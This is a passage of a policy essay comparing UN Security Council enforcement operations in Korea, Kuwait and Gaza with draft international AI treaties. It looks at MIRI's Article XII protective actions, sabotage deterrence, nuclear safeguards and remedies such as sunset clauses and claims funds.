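The resolution is weakest on accountability for harm. The Council authorized the Board and its member states to arrange the "privileges and immunities" of the force's personnel, but it did not create a claims office, a court or an inquiry. Since the Board has its own legal personality, a contributing government could argue that the Board is responsible for its soldiers' acts. The European Court's judgment on the Dutch checkpoint in Iraq would make that argument harder for Albania, which is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, if it kept full command over its contingent. Morocco and Uganda, which Israel's foreign minister has named as contributors, are not bound by the Convention.

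### The mission that Israel approved

Israel decides whether a force authorized by the Council can enter Gaza. Its army controls more than 60 per cent of the territory, according to Arab News' *International force for Gaza says aims to deploy up to 500 troops*, and most of the population is crowded into the rest. In July 2026 Israel's security cabinet reportedly approved a limited deployment, but Netanyahu suspended it under pressure from far-right ministers. American officials kept pressing for deployment, and on 29 November his caretaker government agreed to an "initial pilot" with "one defined mission: disarming Hamas". Its foreign ministry added that no reconstruction would begin until Hamas had disarmed and the whole territory was demilitarized.

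The Council's mandate for the force includes disarming armed groups, helping to secure the borders, protecting civilians and humanitarian operations, training Palestinian police and helping to secure aid corridors. Reuters' *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026) described Israel's version of the mandate as narrower. Israel cannot amend a Council resolution, but the force needs the Israeli army's cooperation to operate in areas the army holds. Arab News reports that Israel has signed an agreement with the Board on the force's legal status.

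On 3 December Jeffers announced that up to 500 troops could enter Gaza within sixty days. They would go to an Israeli-controlled area of Rafah, in the south. The long-term plan is for 20,000 troops and 12,000 Palestinian police. He said the first contingent would have to protect itself and secure the roads before taking on other tasks. According to Al Bayan's *غزة.. قوة الاستقرار تستعد لنشر 500 جندي خلال شهرين*, he described the rules of engagement as defensive and expected little contact with civilians at this stage. He also promised that the force would not hinder the Israeli army's response to imminent threats.

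The first troops will therefore not do what Israel approved, or most of what the Council authorized. Berman points out in *Chief of international Gaza force says 500 troops to deploy to Rafah* that the Board's own disarmament plan, which Hamas accepted in July, gives the force a minor part in collecting weapons. Hamas is to hand them over to a committee of Palestinian administrators, with help from the new police. Israel has not let the committee into Gaza or let the police recruits leave for training in Egypt. It has also not accepted the disarmament plan, under which Israeli troops would withdraw as Hamas gives up its weapons in stages.

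Russia's warning about troop contributors has held up better than the American promise that the force would soon secure Gaza's streets. Indonesia put its planned deployment on hold in March. Arab News quotes Kobi Michael, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, as saying that he saw no country willing to disarm Hamas by force. Soldiers who avoid fighting are less likely to become a party to the conflict, the outcome Russia feared, but they cannot force Hamas to disarm.

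The day after Israel's decision, Mladenov told the Council that both Israel and Hamas were to blame for the delays, and Waltz urged Israel to let the committee in. Netanyahu rejected the criticism and blamed Hamas, according to AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026). Arab News, citing a Reuters report, reported that the first troops were unlikely to enter before January 2027. At his December briefing, Jeffers did not set a deadline for disarmament or say what the force would do if Hamas kept its weapons.

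## Who would enforce an international agreement on AI

The Gaza force has a Security Council resolution, a commander and an end date, but very few soldiers. No global treaty yet limits the AI that governments or companies may build, and no existing agreement on AI provides for armed enforcement. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, also admits states outside Europe, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its members need not apply it to national security. Since 2023, researchers have drafted stricter agreements, two of which would allow one state to attack another's data centres without the Security Council's permission.

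### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023, and the American Secretary of State chaired another meeting in 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. On 23 September 2026, France convened a meeting at which heads of AI companies spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told members that none of them could contain the threat alone.

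President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that it should help countries share best practices, not set up "a global regulatory scheme", according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted closer cooperation on regulation and emergency response. The United States can veto any resolution, so the Council will not enforce limits on AI while this remains American policy.

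Talks between the United States and China went further, partly because their goals were more modest. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use "artificial superintelligence", or ASI, to mean an AI much better than people at every mental task, which does not yet exist.

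The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

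Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips among the remaining disputes. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

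At a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the same summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in signatories' markets. Governments with large markets could enforce this condition without soldiers. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published another set of principles at a gathering of the major AI companies with King Charles III (Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026)).

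Negotiators have had less success with binding rules. The UN began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013, but efforts to negotiate a treaty on them recently suffered a setback, which Goldberg and Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discuss in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. They say governments agree that AI is risky but disagree about why, with a particularly wide gap between rich and poor countries. An enforcement body would need governments to agree on what makes AI risky before it could call anything a breach.

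### Five proposals

The most detailed enforcement plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that artificial superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its governance team published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty draft describes itself as illustrative and its drafters as "not well-versed in international law".

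Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Two other proposals do not call for force. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 to cap the computing power used to train AI. In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*.

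| Proposal | Who finds a breach | Who may act | By what means | Who decides it is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | National intelligence services, inspectors, whistleblowers | Any member state | Sanctions first, then seizure, sabotage or military attack | The coalition |
| Draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It | The same, with inspectors from a new agency | Any member state | The same | The agency or the acting state |
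| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each state's intelligence services | Any state that is able to | Cyberattack, then physical attack | The attacking state |
| Compute-cap treaty | An agency that states would still have to negotiate | Left to negotiation | No armed force | Left to negotiation |
| CIGI convention | Left to later protocols | Left to later protocols | No armed force | Left to later protocols |

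### A council of two

MIRI's agreement would halt progress towards ASI, possibly for decades. Its main limits are on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

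Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so cheating with only unmonitored chips would be very slow.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. Both would have to approve any action, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the monitoring. They could add members later and invite other governments to take part in debates. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and they expect a small council to adapt the rules faster than a large one.

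Everyone else would face heavy burdens. A French laboratory planning a run of 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and either could refuse. The technical body would have to pass all its information, unfiltered, to those two governments. States that stayed out could not own or operate chips that might lead to ASI.

Much of the evidence of cheating would come from national intelligence services. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host government would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But because approval needs consensus, the United States and China, the two countries most able to build ASI, could each block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement.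 The agreement would instead rely on the two governments watching each other through their own intelligence services.

An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council then found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

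### Article XII

Member states would not have to wait for that recommendation. Under Article XII, which is almost the same in both drafts, "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is developing ASI in breach of the rules or is about to. The state taking action judges the evidence itself and does not need a vote first. Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

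Two other provisions make this permission broader than it looks. Under Article II, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An attacker would therefore only have to show that a training run was too large, even if its operators wanted a medical model. Article XII also covers breaches of the ban on certain research. Such work may need only a few people and ordinary computers, so evidence of it would usually be much weaker than evidence of a secret data centre.

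Under the article, Protective Actions must also be a last resort, necessary and proportionate. The acting state must minimize harm to civilians wherever practical, and may not use the threat as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, but only "at initiation or as soon as security permits", so the target could get no warning before the attack.

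Under the text in If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, an operation must end without delay on any one of three events:

- The agency certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased.
- Somebody verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed the chips or other assets.
- The acting state tells the agency that it has determined the threat to be over.

The clause letting the attacker judge that the threat has passed only allows it to stop, and the agency's certificate would oblige it to stop even if it disagreed. Letting the attacker judge its own case is more dangerous at the beginning, when nobody can overrule its reading of the evidence. An attacker could also declare success too early, perhaps because the war had become unpopular, and leave the project half destroyed and better hidden.

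MIRI's version has a different weakness, which is how enforcement ends. Action ceases when "the coalition" verifies that the threat no longer exists, but each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. If the United States or China were the attacker, it could apparently veto the finding that would end its own operation, much like a reverse veto in the Security Council.

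In the book's draft, members also promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations and not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each operation afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use its ordinary remedies against the attacker, including a call for sanctions. Article XII does not mention compensation for people injured by a mistaken attack.

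The two drafts differ most over who would do the reviewing. Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would give an International Superintelligence Agency a council of 15, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected by all member states. Each council member would have one vote, and a majority could approve an inspection in the United States or China. This is fairer than the MIRI paper's council of two, but much less likely to win over either government, since both already have a veto at the UN. They might accept the MIRI council, but only because neither would have to fear an adverse ruling.

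The best argument for letting one state act alone is speed. A training run can finish in weeks, a council can deadlock, and the world could not recover from a single failure if the drafters are right about ASI. Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines would allow states to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

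That concession is realistic, but a treaty can still make such an attack easier or harder to justify. Article XII makes it easier by providing a legal argument in advance and a request that others not retaliate. A false alarm would be very dangerous, because a nuclear-armed target might not believe that the missiles were meant only for its computers.

### The Security Council's part

Of the proposals that consider using force, only the two treaty drafts give the Security Council a role, and it is a small one. They list an appeal to the Council, trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans as examples of steps that should normally come before a Protective Action. Because these are only examples, a state could arguably try the other three and skip the appeal, and in an emergency it could skip all four. If a state did appeal and Russia vetoed a resolution, Article XII would still permit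 the attack.

Scher and colleagues mention another route, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose executive council brings serious violations to the attention of the UN General Assembly and Security Council. An AI council could bring its recommendations to them in the same way. The Security Council could then authorize force, but the United States and China, where companies do most of the advanced AI work, could veto its use against themselves.

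Without Security Council authorization, the drafts rely on self-defence under Article 51, which they argue may have to come before any attack. But training a model is not an armed attack, and even lawyers who accept self-defence against an imminent attack usually want evidence that one is coming. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad, arguing that Iraq would use it to build atomic weapons. The Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter but imposed no sanctions.

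Members of an AI treaty could argue that by joining, they had consented to attacks on their own territory. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still holds if the state objects when the attack happens. States outside the treaty would not have consented, so the UN Charter's ban on force would still protect them. A Security Council resolution authorizing force would remove the problem, so even a state that trusted Article XII would have a reason to ask for one.

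### Sabotage without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals would fear a state close to building ASI because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore have reason to wreck the project first. The three call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already describes the position of the leading powers.

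The means escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then to open attacks on power supplies and finally on data centres. To keep the stand-off stable, the three advise governments to tell one another what these steps are, build data centres away from cities, and accept some transparency. No body authorizes any of these steps, so each government judges the evidence for itself and decides whether a rival has gone too far and when to stop.

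Threatening a rival's data centres avoids the need for rivals to sign a treaty, but it leaves them without an agreed rule. In the Cold War, a nuclear attack would have been hard to mistake for anything else. Intelligence services would have to judge a rival's progress towards ASI from partial reports about chips, electricity and staff, and two services could interpret them differently. The threat also works only while the data centres are visible and vulnerable, so governments have an incentive to hide or bury them. A clear limit of the kind MIRI proposes would help even if no council enforced it, because each side would know which limit the other was monitoring.

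Both plans begin with milder measures, mainly export controls on chips. The United States already imposes such controls without international authorization. Under the licences Bessent described in November, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could obtain. The controls target China, which would share MIRI's council with the United States, and China's ministries objected to the latest ones.

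### Agreements that leave force out

In 2023, when few people had written in detail about AI treaties, Miotti and Wasil proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train any model. Their draft would commit members to prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers, open channels of communication and avoid an arms race. It left enforcement to an international agency that members would negotiate later. The proposal is now mainly of historical interest, but MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is based on the same central idea.

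The CIGI proposal is modeled on climate diplomacy, in which states signed a general convention in 1992 and added binding targets in a protocol five years later. Governments would first agree on common aims, such as sharing the benefits of AI and reducing its global risks. They would then negotiate detailed rules in separate protocols, which they could revise as the technology changed. States could join early without accepting inspections or penalties. But they could then fail to agree on any protocols, just as they never concluded the agreements to supply armed forces that Article 43 of the UN Charter called for.

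These proposals are the closest to what governments were doing in late 2026. If talks on Guterres's framework began, it would probably also start with general commitments. The channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the ones Miotti and Wasil wanted.

### Whether shared fear would be enough

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that states may need much less enforcement than this. Advocates of an American crash programme to build artificial superintelligence, modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb, assume that the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman reply that, on the same assumptions, a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that both sides should prefer restraint if each can trust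 the other. They call this a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state scores 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, its average score is 4p for holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, for racing. Holding back is then the better choice whenever p is above two-thirds. Inspections that raised each side's confidence above that level would be enough, without any threat of attack.

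If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3p + 2, where p is the probability that the other state holds back. That is more than the 4p from restraint for every possible p, so only a penalty, not more trust, would make restraint worthwhile. In the original version, cooperation also becomes fragile if falling behind would be a disaster. If the state that alone holds back scores −20, restraint is the better choice only when p exceeds about 96%, and few inspection systems could provide that much confidence.

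The argument therefore depends on how governments rank these outcomes. Xi's remarks about human control and the Shenzhen understanding suggest that both governments see some common danger. But Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, and Bessent called American technological superiority the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both statements imply that the US government still expects to gain from staying ahead.

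Countries other than the United States and China would also have to share the fear. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

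## Whether AI enforcement would follow the same course

If the United States and China halted work on ASI and another country carried on, somebody would have to stop it. The Security Council's record since 1950 suggests an argument about who that would be:

1. An agreement on AI would have no armed forces of its own.
2. Only a few states could stop a determined violator.
3. A serious breach would look urgent.
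4. The agreement would be vague about what counts as a breach, or about how far a response could go.
5. The strongest members would therefore act when and how they chose, and the agreement's institutions would approve what they did.

"Drift" is a fair name for this, because no government has to plan the outcome. Nobody at San Francisco designed delegated enforcement either.

### Testing the premises

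No proposal gives an AI agency soldiers, but an agency could still have a good deal of control if it held the dangerous equipment itself. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would manage or own every atomic activity dangerous to world security (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Any other body that ran such a plant would have been breaking the rules by that fact alone, leaving inspectors little to argue about. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead let companies and governments keep their chips in monitored buildings, so a government that expelled the inspectors would still have the chips.

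The number of states that could stop a violator depends on how well the violator protected its site. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities for nine days before American aircraft joined in, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies inside a mountain. Most data centres are above ground, and they depend on large power lines, so a medium-sized country could damage one with missiles or a cyberattack. If governments buried their data centres, fewer states could stop a violator.

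The case for urgency dates from the early nuclear age. Baruch said that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and estimated that a state that illegally seized one of the authority's plants could build a weapon within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. An AI breach could move faster, depending on how many chips the violator had hidden. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 1,000 hidden H100 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days, and 10,000 would do so in just over a day, probably before any council had met.

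Crossing the limit would not in itself be a catastrophe, because Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect an AI to be dangerous, leaving a margin. A run a hundred times the limit would occupy the same 10,000 chips for about four months and draw more than ten megawatts throughout. But the margin shrinks as methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable AI in a little over four days.

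Governments could therefore gain time for procedure by writing an agreement that restricts research early or allows fewer chips. Scher and colleagues accept that if states decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They leave the chips in place to make the agreement easier to accept, even though this shortens the warning time.

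The drafts are less vague than any Council authorization because their main limits are numbers. Their conditions for using force are less clear. A state may act on "credible evidence" that somebody intends to develop ASI, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test for that ability. Negotiators might also make the numbers vaguer to win votes. According to the United Nations record, Slovenia, Somalia and Guyana all voted for Resolution 2803, on Gaza, although in the debate Slovenia asked for clear terms of reference for the Board of Peace, Somalia complained of "limited clarity" about the UN's role, and Guyana objected to preconditions for the Palestinian Authority's role that were "not measurable".

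The premises are mostly sound, but the conclusion needs another one, because they explain why strong states would act but not why those states would want anyone's approval. In 1990 the United States needed bases, Arab allies, other countries' money and a vote in Congress, and a resolution helped with most of these. An air strike on a data centre might take one night and need no allies, and a cyberattack might never become public. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in about 2010, without asking the Council for authorization.

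### Four texts side by side

The five questions that apply to the Council's operations also apply to Article XII of the draft AI treaty. The table compares the article with the resolutions for Korea, Kuwait and Gaza. "Silent" means the text does not address the matter.

| Question | Resolution 84 (Korea) | Resolution 678 (Kuwait) | Resolution 2803 (Gaza) | Article XII (draft AI treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
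| Who starts it? | Silent; the United States had already begun | States co-operating with Kuwait, if Iraq did not comply by 15 January 1991 | States working with the Board of Peace, in consultation with Egypt and Israel | Any member state with "credible evidence" |
| Who commands? | A commander chosen by the United States | Silent; in practice American and Saudi generals | A "unified command acceptable to the BoP" | Silent; in practice the acting state |
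| Who receives reports? | The Council, "as appropriate" | The Council, "regularly" | The Council, from the Board, every six months | The public, at the start or "as soon as security permits" |
| Who decides it is over? | Silent; in practice the United States | Silent; in practice the United States | The Council, with an end date of 31 December 2027 | The coalition or the acting state |
| Who answers for harm? | Silent | Silent | Silent on claims; the Board and its members may arrange immunity for the troops | The acting state, to a council that can call for sanctions |

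Article XII is stricter than the two older resolutions because it rules out regime change and requires stated end conditions and a later review. In the version from the book If Anyone Builds It, the reviewing council must report its findings to a conference of all the parties, so smaller members would at least hear them.

The treaty's great weakness is that, under Article XII, members would authorize every future operation on the day they joined. For Korea, Kuwait and Gaza, the Council voted on each crisis separately. The treaty has no end date, so the permission would not expire. A departing member would have to give twelve months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Even then, the permission would allow an attack on it if there were credible evidence against it.

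### Nuclear safeguards

Governments faced the same problem in 1946. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and told the commission that no veto should protect them. Under his plan, the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would dispose of them once the control system was working. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, relayed a report that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had instead proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks. Time reported that other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

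The commission adopted a report containing the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko again objected to giving up the veto (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution endorsing the commission's work. The Soviet objection to giving up the veto had some force, because the United States alone had the bomb and would probably have carried out any punishment.

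The system governments did accept is weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but cannot punish anyone. Its Board of Governors has 35 members, none with a veto. The board can find by majority vote that a state has broken its inspection agreement and report the state to the Security Council. The board has reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had disclosed their own breaches. The Council took no action on Syria, whose suspected reactor Israel had bombed in 2007.

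The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test, and on Iran two months later. It tightened both sets several times. It cited Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of force, so that no government could claim the resolutions authorized an attack, as the United States had claimed of older resolutions on Iraq. North Korea kept its weapons, but Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, and the Council lifted most of the sanctions on it.

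The 2015 resolution was designed so that a veto could not stop sanctions from returning. If a party to the deal reported serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China refused to recognize the result, so the sanctions were formally restored, but the permanent members did not agree to enforce them.

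By then two states had used force without the Council's authorization. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined in on 22 June. On 28 February 2026 the two countries began a much wider war, which the Council had not authorized either, according to Middle East Eye. Israel's prime minister said the second attack would help Iranians take their destiny into their own hands, which is a wider aim than Article XII would allow.

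The United States wrote to the Council on both occasions. After the 2025 strikes it claimed collective self-defence of Israel, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*. It relied on Article 51 again in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026). Article 51 requires states to report at once, but the letter was dated ten days after the fighting began. McBrien (2026), in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*, quotes the letter's description of the attacks as "necessary and proportionate".

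Many lawyers were unconvinced. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls the strikes of June 2025 "manifest violations" of the UN Charter. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* criticizes the March letter's justification as unserious. The American government later described the war as "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict", and Just Security replied that the government had still not shown an armed attack by Iran on either country. The American claim resembles the 2003 argument that Resolution 678's authorization of force had revived, but it rests on an old conflict instead of an old resolution, so it depends even less on the Council.

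In more than sixty years of nuclear inspections, the Council has never responded to an IAEA report by authorizing force. The closest case is the bombing of Iraq in 1998, when the United States and Britain relied on an eight-year-old resolution. Strong states therefore seem at least as likely to bypass an AI agreement as to seek approval under it. The cases are few, however, and Iran was an old enemy of both states that attacked it. North Korea, which had China as a neighbour and artillery within range of Seoul, went further with its weapons but faced only sanctions. The attackers' choice of target may have had more to do with enmity and risk than with any treaty.

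The 2025 strikes on Iran bypassed the inspection system and also damaged it. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and three months later Opinio Juris warned of a "verification gap". An attack on one data centre might likewise end inspections of all the others.

### Violators that nobody could police

The coalitions the Council authorized fought governments and armed groups that had no veto and were usually much weaker than the coalition. The parties most able to break an AI agreement are the United States, China, and companies based there, and no coalition could coerce either country without suffering unacceptable losses. A company that broke the rules would normally answer to its own government, which could protect the project and keep it secret if it wanted the model.

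The drift argument is therefore strongest for laboratories outside the United States and China. A laboratory in a third country could face two lead states, each with its own intelligence service and a seat on the agreement's council. An American laboratory would have to worry about its own government and about what China was willing to risk.

Rivals can sometimes police each other without a lead state. The United States and the Soviet Union each verified the other's compliance with their nuclear missile treaties. Under the START I treaty of 1991, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The harshest penalty for cheating was the other side's withdrawal, as when the United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Scher and colleagues mention a more direct method for AI, in which each government could permanently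 shut off the other's chip clusters by remote switch. This would need no troops, but each government would have to be very confident that the other would not use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they think an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. But the two would probably not be easy to distinguish while they use the same chips, and inspectors might have to determine whether a building was training a new model or running an old one. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a state that expected ASI to defeat its nuclear deterrent might strike first, hoping to keep the war limited.

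Two leading countries might also protect each other. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could amend the terms for all members by agreeing between themselves. The treaty's technical body could permit particular training runs above the limit, and only those two governments could block its decision. In 1994, permanent members loosely linked their support for one another's operations in Rwanda, Georgia and Haiti. A similar bargain over AI would exempt the United States and China from limits that still bound other countries.

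### Chips instead of troops

Enforcers could also cut off the supply of chips without using soldiers or directly killing anyone. Under the draft, members would give fourteen days' notice before moving AI chips, the technical body would have to approve each transfer, and states outside the agreement would get none. The oil patrol off Beira failed because Rhodesia could import oil through South Africa. Advanced chips have fewer alternative routes, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

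Very few governments could cut off a country's supply of chips. More than thirty countries were able to contribute to the war over Kuwait, but hardly any could contribute to a chip embargo. The United States has the most influence because its export rules apply to foreign companies that use American technology. A chip embargo could therefore be worse than a military coalition on the test of dominance, although it would be far better for the people it was used against. A country that the council wrongly accused would have to appeal to the same governments that had cut it off.

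Taiwan makes this harder because it is not a UN member and China claims it. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips. However, both superpowers want the chips Taiwan makes, while its reactors matter mainly to Taiwan. China would probably object to any arrangement that gave Taiwan a formal say.

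An embargo is also slow, since it does nothing about chips that a violator already has. It would help least in the emergencies for which the drafters wrote Article XII.

### Remedies and what they cost in time

The Council's experience suggests five safeguards: a sunset clause, stated conditions for stopping, a court to hear claims, a separate body to decide whether a breach has occurred, and voting rights for the states that contribute. The standard reply to all five is Baruch's warning that "to delay may be to die." That reply is weaker against the first three, because they would take effect only after an operation had begun.

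A sunset clause could let a state act at once but require approval to continue. The draft already has such a clause for its technical rules. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a training limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The same rule for Protective Actions would restrain a blockade or a long campaign of sabotage. It would do little to restrain an air strike, which would be over within hours, though it would prevent anyone from citing the old permission years later.

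An authorization to use force should have an end date, but the inspectors' mandate should not. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed. If an AI inspectorate needed regular renewal, any member with a veto could shut it down the same way.

Setting end conditions takes the acting state almost no effort, because it can write them while it plans. But under Article XII it would also have a say in whether they had been met. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, and applying that rule to AI enforcement would remove the acting state's say. It would also revive, in a narrower form, the demand that the Soviet Union refused in 1946, and neither Washington nor Beijing has given any sign of accepting it.

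A claims court would hear cases only after the damage was done, so it could not delay a response, though governments might hesitate more if they expected to pay. A compensation fund is more realistic, because the United States and China would be unlikely to accept a court's judgments. The draft already makes the members of its executive council pay the regular budget, and they could pay into a fund on the same scale before anyone was hurt. The families of technicians killed in a mistaken strike could then claim compensation without first proving that a great power had broken the law.

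Having a separate body decide whether there has been a breach would take time, but it is probably the most valuable of the five. In 2003 Tony Blair decided himself that Iraq was in breach, and American inspectors later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The draft's deadlines for an explanation and an inspection add up to about a week if the council decides quickly. That is too slow to stop a one-day training run but fast enough to stop a four-month one, so the strength of the objection about speed depends on how much margin the agreement has kept.

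A body that can make findings without a veto does not guarantee restraint. The IAEA's board, where no state has a veto, found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day without waiting for the Security Council. Such findings can give an attacker a better excuse, but they can also show that an attacker has no case.

Giving contributors a vote, in the spirit of Article 44 of the Charter, would slow an attack the most. In AI enforcement, the important contributors would be the states that make chips, host data centres or supply inspectors. They would carry more weight than the smaller allies did in Korea because they could withhold something the leaders need, but the draft gives them no vote.

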